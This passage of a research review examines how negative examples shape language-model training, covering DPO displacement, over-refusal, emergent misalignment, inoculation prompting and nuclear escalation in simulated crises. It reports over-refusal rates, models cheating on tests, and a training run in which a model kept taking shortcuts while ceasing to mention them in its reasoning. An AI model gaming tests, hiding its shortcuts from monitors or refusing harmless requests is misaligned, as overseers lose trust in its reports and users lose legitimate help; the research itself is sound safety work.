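Suppose the preferred response is the plain answer about the bicycle lock, and the rejected response is the same answer plus one sentence on the best time to try it unseen. The shared text cancels in *s<sub>l</sub>* − *s<sub>w</sub>*, leaving only the embeddings from the added sentence. Razin and colleagues found that over 99% of inner products between embeddings from paired responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. If that also holds here, the CHES score will be positive and will grow with the length of the addition.

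Adding one violation to an acceptable response makes the label reliable, but by this measure the resulting pair is risky for DPO. Replacing a sentence would probably be safer than adding one. For instance, the acceptable reply could say when the local locksmith is open, and the rejected one could instead say when to try the lock without being seen.

In mathematics, nearly identical pairs cause another problem. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two solutions that differ only in whether 3 + 5 equals 8 or 7. The model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, so it already prefers the correct solution by a factor of 16. If the two started out equally likely and β is 0.1, DPO's weighting factor *w* has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.43, so DPO still penalizes a solution that is correct except for one digit at almost full strength.

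A near miss should do more good than harm when the model already represents the violation as a large difference, when its other likely responses are acceptable, and when the training method limits the penalty. Displacement should dominate when the responses differ only in quality or style, when training continues long after the model has learned to separate them, or when the likeliest alternative is harmful. Two refusals of a burglar's request meet most of the conditions for displacement. The effect of training on a good and a bad reply to a locksmith's apprentice is harder to predict. If both replies lose probability, the model might refuse more often or give a fuller guide to theft, and experiments on refusals can't show which.

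The training method also makes a large difference. On one test, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' minimally revised answers helped far more with a loss that treats each response separately than with DPO.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tried to keep the useful part of pairs whose two responses have similar ratings. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating difference and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Smaller differences gave worse results. Many developers discard such pairs, but about half of the dataset has a rating difference below 1.0. Pang and colleagues used DPO on the clearer pairs and then SFT on the 7,387 pairs with a difference below 0.5. This combination, called MixDPO, beat plain DPO on three benchmarks.

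However, SFT doesn't use the rejected responses, so MixDPO's results show only that close pairs contain good examples worth imitating, not whether their negative examples are useful. Its pairs are also close in rating, but they may not be close in wording or CHES score. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes keeping the comparison by treating ambiguous pairs as evidence about an underlying objective instead of training on them with a DPO-style loss.

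### Filtering the pairs or changing the loss

In the refusal experiment, the most effective fix was to remove pairs whose two responses were similar. When Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, the models refused more often than they had before training. They adjusted the scores for length because longer rejected responses tend to score higher whatever their content. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

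Discarding at least 85% of the data is drastic, though most of the discarded data was harmful to train on. The remaining pairs tended to contain one refusal and one response that complied. A developer with absolute labels could make much the same selection without calculating embeddings, by keeping only pairs in which one response is acceptable and the other is not. DPO on SORRY-Bench's own human-labelled responses, which came from many models, also avoided displacement.

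Another common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, so that training directly rewards the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

In the refusal experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, also find it hard to choose the weight α. DPO rewards the preferred response with a strength of β*w*, which is at most β, and the SFT term adds a constant α. With the common settings of 0.1 for β and 1 for α, the SFT term is at least ten times as strong as DPO's reward, and its share grows as *w* shrinks. When Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, this loss pushed the probability of the preferred responses towards 1 and moved the model far from its reference. Their analysis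 predicts that DPO's original problem returns if α is much smaller.

They blame that problem on the logarithm in DPO's loss. Suppose the preferred response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Taking 0.05 from the rejected response halves its probability and lowers its logarithm by 0.69. Adding the same 0.05 to the preferred response raises its logarithm by only 0.12. The loss therefore falls much faster when training suppresses the rejected response, and it can keep falling as that response's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the preferred one.

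Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, limits how much training can gain in this way. In the loss, it replaces the model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the current and starting probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With λ at 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half of the starting probability. Reducing the rejected response's probability to zero therefore improves the loss no more than doubling the preferred response's probability would. When training on a single pair, this guarantees that the preferred response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its starting probability, half in this case, as long as the loss falls at every step. For a 100-token response, that allows an average fall in probability of only 0.7% per token.

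Cho and colleagues compared this method with DPO, DPO with the added SFT term, and DPOP, which adds a penalty only when the preferred response falls below its starting probability. The table gives scores for instruction following (IFEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Method | IFEval, Qwen 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
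| DPO with SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest each time, but by less than a point over the best alternative in this group, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. They did not test whether it makes a model safer. For a serious rule, the bound has the same drawback as negative preference optimization, because the penalty can fade while a dangerous response is still far too common.

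Mao and colleagues remove the comparison between responses altogether. An ordinary reward weakens as a token becomes more likely, and their bidirectional negative feedback loss makes the penalty weaken in the same way as a token becomes less likely. Leaving aside an adjustment for response length, the force on the score of a token with current probability *p* and starting probability *p*<sub>ref</sub> is

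$$\text{force} = \begin{cases} p\,\dfrac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}} & \text{if } p < p_{\text{ref}} \\[2mm] 1-p & \text{if } p \ge p_{\text{ref}} \end{cases}$$

If a token in a rejected response starts at a probability of 0.8, the force pushing it down falls from 0.2 to 0.1 by the time its probability reaches 0.4. Under a plain penalty, the force would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 over the same range. Because the loss reduces the force on each response separately, it needs no paired responses and has no β to set.

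Mao and colleagues tested it on three models. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and length-adjusted win rates on Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers to difficult user questions with those of a reference model.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | GSM8K | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | GSM8K | Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 33.9 | 78.5 | 19.2 | 42.7 | 54.9 | 87.9 |
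| DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 | 29.8 | 42.2 | 77.3 | 88.5 |
| Bidirectional feedback | 54.8 | 77.0 | 35.2 | 39.7 | 77.5 | 88.0 |

With Llama, the new loss avoided most of DPO's damage to mathematics but gained less on Arena-Hard. With Mistral the trade-off was reversed, and with Gemma the two losses hardly differed. Another test removed one response at random from every Llama pair. The Arena-Hard score was still 49.3, and GSM8K rose to 80.1. A model trained with this loss can therefore learn from unpaired good and negative examples, although the experiment doesn't separate their contributions. None of these benchmarks measures refusals or harmful answers.

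More recent papers propose other causes and fixes. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to a few outlier tokens and to the lack of normalisation in DPO's implicit reward, the log-ratio of current to starting probability. It adds a term that mainly corrects unlikely tokens. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the distance measure used to keep the model near its reference, and *ACPO* (2026) places asymmetric constraints on training for models that process images and text. With so many competing fixes, it would be too early to treat any change to the loss as a general solution. Choosing better pairs has the most direct evidence for safety, but that evidence comes mainly from one experiment on two fairly small models.

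### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

Something similar can happen to behaviour in reinforcement learning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers see when a model plans to take a shortcut, such as satisfying a test without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too.

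Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, states that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Yet features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Those the model did not mention then rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in vocabulary would therefore greatly overstate the fall in openly discussed shortcuts. The model may have discussed each one more briefly, or in words the count did not cover.

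Google's run was small and not part of any production model. In a similar run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, since models often learn more of them during reinforcement learning anyway.

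The result is similar to what Razin and colleagues found in DPO, though the mechanism may differ. If a model is penalised after taking a shortcut and saying so, it can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving out the admission. The second change is much smaller, only a few words, and it keeps whatever reward the shortcut earns. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A penalty based on the finished solution would apply to a shortcut whether or not the model mentioned it, and developers could still read the reasoning for shortcuts their checks had missed.

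## Labelled harmful responses in safety training

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, DPO made models less safe, probably because most of the rejected responses were themselves refusals. A fairer test of negative examples would use rejected responses that people had judged harmful. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that penalises such responses, called distributional dispreference optimization (D2O).

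### Harmful responses against the model's own

Their data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, where even the preferred response is often harmful, so Duan and colleagues discarded it and kept only the rejected one, for about 14,000 prompts. To replace the missing good responses, they sampled eleven answers to each prompt from the model itself, Alpaca-7B. While sampling, they added instructions to the prompts, including some that asked for moral behaviour, because many of Alpaca's ordinary answers were harmful too. The loss is

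$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{11}\sum_{i=1}^{11} \log \rho(y_i) - \alpha \log \rho(y_l)\Big)\Big]$$

where *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>11</sub> are the samples, *y<sub>l</sub>* is the harmful response, and ρ is again the ratio of a response's current probability to its starting probability. Duan and colleagues set α and β to 0.1, so this is DPO's loss with an average over eleven samples in place of one preferred response. A sample that happens to be harmful gets only an eleventh of the reward.

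The table compares D2O with other ways of training the same model. The harm and helpfulness scores come from reward models trained on the same dataset. The last column shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each version to the original Alpaca. Ties don't count as wins, so a figure below 50 doesn't necessarily mean the version is worse than Alpaca.

| Training | Harm (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins, % |
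|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| SFT on the human-preferred responses | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1 |
| SFT on the model's own samples | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7 |
| Plain penalty on harmful responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1 |
| Fading penalty on harmful responses | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3 |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4 |
| DPO, own samples against harmful responses | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4 |
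| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8 |
| D2O, samples drawn without instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8 |

D2O reduced harm the most. DPO had a harm score of −3.16 even when trained on the full dataset, which has 23 times as many human labels. Two human raters who compared responses to 200 prompts also found D2O's answers the least harmful.

Duan and colleagues describe this as alignment using only negative examples, but the instructions indirectly supply good ones. Without the instructions, D2O hardly improved on the original model, presumably because it was rewarding harmful samples. Imitating the instructed samples without the penalty lowered the harm score by 2.8 points, and the fading penalty without the samples lowered it by 2.3. D2O lowered it by 5.6, so both parts seem to matter about equally. Imitation alone also cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 38.6 to 27.0,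 while D2O left it unchanged.

The model became safer but less helpful. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to select better samples in a test with another model, Phi-3-mini, the harm score hardly changed (−15.13 to −15.35), but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. In this test, the harmful responses had already taught the model most of what it would learn about avoiding harm, and improving the good examples mainly made it more helpful.

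Later methods, including those of Abdolmaleki and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, also combined a penalty with something to keep the model from changing too much. But none of the measures in the table counts refusals of harmless requests, the most likely side effect of this kind of training. Several recent studies address these refusals by choosing the requests as carefully as the responses.

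### Harmless requests that look harmful

A model that learns only from things it must not do can satisfy its training by refusing too much, because the rule "nothing is allowed" is consistent with any number of rejections. Over-refusal mostly affects requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives the example of "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program.

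Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how far refusals spread. They took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and used SFT to train it on harmful requests paired with refusals. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmful request, changing only what was needed to make it harmless. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a cabinet legally.

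The model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before training and all of them afterwards. It also refused 96% of looser paraphrases that left out much of the original detail, such as a question about how to obtain documents safely in an office. When Xue and colleagues assigned 80% of the training weight to ordinary instructions with helpful answers, the model still refused 71% of the close versions and 45% of the loose ones.

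This training used no penalties. The model learned by imitating refusals, which were good responses, so over-refusal doesn't depend on negative examples. It can arise whenever a model is trained only on prompts it should refuse, including when the training penalises harmful replies.

The remedy was to also train on helpful answers to the harmless versions. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these matched requests with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from a public dataset, also called Alpaca. The table gives averages of the individual scores over five sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones.

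| Model and training | Harmless requests refused, % | Harmful requests not refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before | 6.5 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3, refusals and ordinary instructions | 89.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3, refusals and matched requests | 28.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5, before | 3.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5, refusals and ordinary instructions | 67.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, refusals and matched requests | 28.5 | 3.2 |

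The matched requests prevented most of the over-refusal but led to a few more answers to harmful requests. The comparison may overstate their benefit, however. With ordinary instructions, Llama refused 96% of school mathematics problems, compared with 1% with the matched requests. These problems look nothing like harmful requests, so something else may have gone wrong in the run with ordinary instructions. The matched requests helped much less on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests with risky-sounding wording, where the model still refused 59.2% of requests, down from 99.9%.

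*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes pairs of requests that are even more alike. Both requests concern the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to argue for a harmful position. Like Winston's near misses, they differ in the one respect that matters, so the model can't use the topic to decide which to refuse. Adding these pairs to training sharply reduced refusals of harmless requests near the boundary, while refusals of harmful ones stayed high.

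A refusal can also be the negative example. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) used 3,000 examples built around harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them reduced over-refusal by 30% with SFT and by 46% with DPO, without making the model less safe. DPO presumably did better because it also penalised the mistaken refusals, though the two methods differ in other ways.

The source of the helpful answers also matters. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes them from the model in training. The model writes four responses to each harmless request that looks suspicious, and it is then trained to imitate one that isn't a refusal. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. It refused all four times on 9% of the requests, which had to be dropped, and these account for about half of all its refusals. The method therefore discards many of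 the requests on which the model most needs correcting. To train on them, another model or a person would have to write the answers.

Studies of safety training need to report both kinds of error, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) does in its audit of many models.

### What happens when a model imitates bad responses

A developer could also include collected harmful responses in the text that the model learns to imitate, instead of penalizing them. If nothing marks the responses as bad, this can damage the model's behaviour far beyond the task in question.

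In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from that work. In one, the model learned to write secure code for the same requests, and its behaviour elsewhere stayed normal. In the other, the training responses contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. This model also seemed normal in the original tests.

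The second control matters a great deal for labels because the same code betrays a customer who asks for a login page but properly answers a teacher who asks for a flawed example. A label of "unacceptable" therefore applies to a response together with its request, and a model can learn very different lessons from the same response if the request changes.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some test questions brought out much more misalignment than others, and that the model's internal activations before training partly predicted which ones.

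These experiments trained models only by imitation, so they can't show whether penalising one kind of misconduct also improves a model's behaviour everywhere else.

A model can still learn from text it is penalised for producing. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, showed passwords to a small model only in examples that trained it not to produce them. In a setup designed to bring out the effect, the model later guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance. This is a reason to keep real secrets out of negative examples, even if the effect is rare.

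### Marking the bad text

Developers can also train a model to imitate bad text that is marked as bad. In conditional training, they put one marker before good text and another before bad text, then start every response with the good marker when people use the model.

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 replies about locks, of which 900 are acceptable and 100 are guides to theft. If it imitates them unmarked, it will write a guide about 10% of the time. Now suppose a labeller puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each reply and gets 5% of each group wrong. The good marker will precede 855 acceptable replies and five guides. If the model learns to imitate the replies that follow each marker, it will write a guide only about 0.6% of the time when given the good marker. This method doesn't need a penalty for guides, and the model still learns from all 1,000 replies.

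Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this during pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models with 124 million parameters. For one set of models, a classifier scored each sentence for toxic content such as insults and threats. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. They ran similar experiments on leaks of personal information and violations of a Python style guide.

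They also compared marking with two alternatives on the same data. Filtering out the bad documents reduced bad output nearly as well as marking, and did better on Python style, but it harmed general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. Unlikelihood training, the penalty that weakens as a token becomes less likely, reduced toxicity considerably but had little effect on personal information or Python style. The model with the toxicity penalty also became very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, a standard test of comprehension, whereas marking slightly improved this ability.

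This is one of the few direct comparisons of penalising, marking and omitting the same bad text. Marking did best overall, but the models were tiny by current standards and the penalty was weak. On toxicity, the penalised model was the most robust to prompts designed to provoke bad output. The marked models were more robust than ordinary ones, but their scores kept worsening over ten rounds of such prompts.

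Marking worked better when it began early. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with marks throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with marks only in the second half and 0.0023 with marks only in the last tenth. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a later project that also adds descriptions to some of its training text, reports another benefit of starting early. After further training on harmless mathematics, attacks succeeded nearly four times as often as before on conventionally pretrained models, but hardly more often on safety-pretrained ones. The models' pretraining differed in several ways, so the marks may explain only part of this result.

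### Failed attempts by agents

Labels can help with mistakes as well as misconduct. In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed negative-aware training for agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. They had a stronger model, GPT-3.5, attempt each task, and kept its failures as well as its successes. They then added a sentence to each task asking for a correct solution if the attempt had succeeded, or an incorrect one if it had failed. When people use the trained agent, it is always asked for a correct solution.

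The fuller version of the work, by Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) in *NAT*, reports results for Llama-2-Chat with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first column is an average over four sets of mathematics problems, and the other two columns cover sets of questions that require several facts.

| Training | Mathematics | HotpotQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
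| SFT on successes | 51.0 | 27.8 | 55.4 |
| DPO | 49.6 | 26.4 | – |
| Successes and unmarked failures | 54.9 | 28.8 | 62.4 |
| Successes and marked failures | 55.9 | 29.6 | 65.8 |

Marked failures worked best, but in mathematics unmarked failures gave most of the same improvement, the opposite of what happened with insecure code. A failed solution may contain several sound steps before the mistake, so a model can learn a lot by imitating it. Di and colleagues mention a similar finding from a 2026 study by Tian and colleagues, where training directly on wrong reasoning improved results on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Imitating a guide to theft has no comparable benefit for a model that is supposed to avoid writing one.

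Marking the failures also prevented only some of the errors they introduced. On one set of mathematics problems, the agent called a tool incorrectly 3.6% of the time after training on successes alone, 10.5% when unmarked failures were added, and 7.9% when the added failures were marked. The quality of the failures mattered more. Training on 2,000 successes alone gave a mathematics score of 55.9. Adding 10,000 marked failures by GPT-3.5 raised it to 64.6, while adding the same number by a weaker Llama model lowered it to 52.7. The weaker model's failures should have done no harm if marking completely stopped bad text from affecting the agent's normal behaviour.

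### Asking for the behaviour during training

Wang and colleagues marked failed responses by asking for a failure in the prompt. Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, apply the same idea to misconduct. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains the model to imitate the responses as usual, and leaves the request out when people use the model. Unlike conditional training, this needs no special marker in everyday use.

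In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4.1 on harmless responses, which were answers to mathematics problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned to use both. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals.

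They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. It greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow task. One dataset contained nothing malicious, only odd artistic tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. An instruction about writing code, with no mention of errors, had no such effect, so the benefit depends on the instruction's content and not merely on changing the training prompt.

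Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad response less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change. This fits the formula for a reward, which raises a response's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the response's current probability. If an instruction raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.90, 1 − *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.10. There is then no need for most of the change that would have made the response likely under every prompt.

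In the other *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems properly than it did after ordinary training on the same data. With two of the four instructions, it also did better than before any training. It had apparently learned to write working code from examples of cheating without picking up much of the cheating.

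The other three tests concerned a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and abusive replies on Reddit. The method helped in each, but its effect depended on the wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

Instructions that brought out more of the behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This supports the explanation about surprise, but the Qwen model is an exception. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, perhaps because it hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, but they still worked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the harmful behaviour, and suggests that this may be because chat models refuse to obey them.

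### When a cue acts as the label

Marks and instructions teach a model to behave badly under one condition and well under another. The bad behaviour remains, and the condition that triggers it may be broader than the developer intended. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts brought the bad behaviour back, and Dubiński and colleagues later examined this more closely.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were for fish, and none of the harmless ones were. The model never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them up to 8.7% of the time when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea, even though none of these were requests for recipes. The recipes had no labels, but fish distinguished the poisonous ones from the harmless ones, so the model used it as a label.

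Insecure code gave a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the usual tests, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the code. Even after training on legitimate requests for insecure code, which had seemed safe in the original work, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when test questions resembled the training prompts.

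Inoculation had the same weakness. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned from 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in the same format as those answers, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in most training runs, but the rate was close to 100% when the inoculation prompt was present. Some instructions that only resembled that prompt, or meant the opposite, also brought the persona back.

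Despite these failures, misalignment was usually much rarer than after ordinary training on the same bad data, and further training can help. After further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, a GPT-4o model previously trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time with the cue. Training GPT-4.1 on its own responses also helped. In a test with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers with the exact inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time when it had written the wrong answers itself, and 21.6% when another model had written them. The same change didn't reliably help Qwen3-32B.

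Finding no bad behaviour on standard questions is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on marked or diluted bad text will behave well. Developers also need to test it on harmless prompts that resemble the bad examples in topic, format or wording, including in features that nobody meant as a label.

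## Escalation in simulated crises between states

In safety training, labellers usually judge one reply to one request. A model that plays a government in a crisis makes a long series of choices, most of them probably unlike anything labellers have judged. Simulated crises therefore test whether restraint learned in ordinary conversations carries over to a very different situation. The simulations show how a trained model behaves, but it is much harder to tell which part of its training is responsible.

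### Eight nations over fourteen days

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early, often-cited study in which eight copies of the same language model each played an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions. The 27 available actions ranged from trade agreements and cyberattacks to a full nuclear attack. After each day, another model summarised the consequences. The players were told in their prompts that their actions would affect the real world, with no mention of a simulation.

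To measure escalation, Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six classes and gave class *x* a score of 2<sup>*x*</sup> − 4. De-escalation scores −2, a status-quo action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A nation scores 30 for a day with one de-escalation, one act of posturing and one violent escalation. The table gives averages over ten runs of a scenario that began without conflict.

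| Model | Human-feedback training | Violent actions, % | Nuclear actions, % | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 2.00 | 0.21 | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | Yes | 0.03 | 0.00 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | Yes | 2.58 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | No | 5.65 | 7.08 | 19.1 |

GPT-4-Base, the one model without human-feedback training, launched by far the most nuclear attacks. In a policy brief on the study, Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, called it the most escalatory and unpredictable model and took this as a sign of how important alignment training is. But GPT-3.5, which had the training, had a slightly higher escalation score, both here and in scenarios that began with an invasion or a cyberattack.

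The published counts explain the difference. GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions as GPT-4-Base, but roughly half of its score came from posturing, while more than half of GPT-4-Base's score came from nuclear attacks. For a question about limits, the number of nuclear attacks is a better measure than the score, so the brief's conclusion is reasonable even though the score doesn't support it.

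The most informative comparison is between GPT-4-Base and GPT-4, which presumably started from the same or a similar pretrained model. GPT-4 launched no nuclear attacks, and its escalation score was about half that of GPT-4-Base. GPT-4's extra training probably made a large difference, but that training combined demonstrations of good responses with human judgements of better and worse ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected responses.

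GPT-4-Base had also not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have been continuing a text about a war more than making decisions for a country. It ended one justification for a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it.", which sounds more like an internet comment than a policy. Its prompts left out the history of actions because it could process less text at once, but checks by Rivera and colleagues suggest that this made little difference.

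### Restraint until the deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They picked actions from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent an accident.

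In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The next table shows how often each model reached three of the upper levels.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It reached that level twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice, once a final nuclear warning and once an expanded nuclear campaign. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices.

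GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario set a deadline, which its average obscures. In games without a deadline, its median highest action was 175 (nuclear posturing), and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, the median rose to 900, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight.

Payne suspects that human-feedback training caused the restraint. Raters reward diplomatic, harmless answers, so a model might learn to avoid escalation even when it is losing a game. On this account, training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation without prohibiting it, and the model crossed that threshold when it faced certain defeat. Even then, it described its nuclear strikes as limited to military targets. But Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the training explanation, and that a different pretrained model could also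 explain the behaviour.

The games are weak evidence for this suspicion, though it is plausible. All three models had presumably been through preference training and only one showed this restraint, so if training was the cause, the particular labels or methods must matter a great deal. The sample is also small. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons 17% of the time, apparently once in six appearances, counting both sides of a game it played against itself. The deadlines also came with their own stories, such as a regime fighting for survival or fear of a first strike, so Payne could not fully separate time pressure from the rest of the scenario.

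GPT-5.2 may have stopped just below the top of the escalation ladder because its training penalised all-out war or, without any such penalty, because it had learned from its training text that all-out war destroys both sides. A penalty on all-out war might favour the next most severe options, just as penalising only the nuclear strike in the earlier crisis example made a conventional strike more likely.

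### Strategy books, objectives and languages

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation to pretraining texts rather than preference training. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Their private doubts rarely become public, so they seldom appear in the pretraining data.

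Panda and Reddie say Payne's hypothesis is that human feedback produces escalation, but Payne credits human feedback with restraining it. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since pretraining could make models prone to escalate and preference training could restrain them until the pressure gets too high. GPT-4-Base, which had only pretraining, fits this account. Rivera and colleagues had also suggested the strategy literature as a cause, but no one in this debate has tested that by changing the training texts.

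If models escalate because of the texts they were trained on, a model penalised for one kind of attack may well choose a different one. Training would then have to include demonstrations of de-escalation, to supply what those texts leave out.

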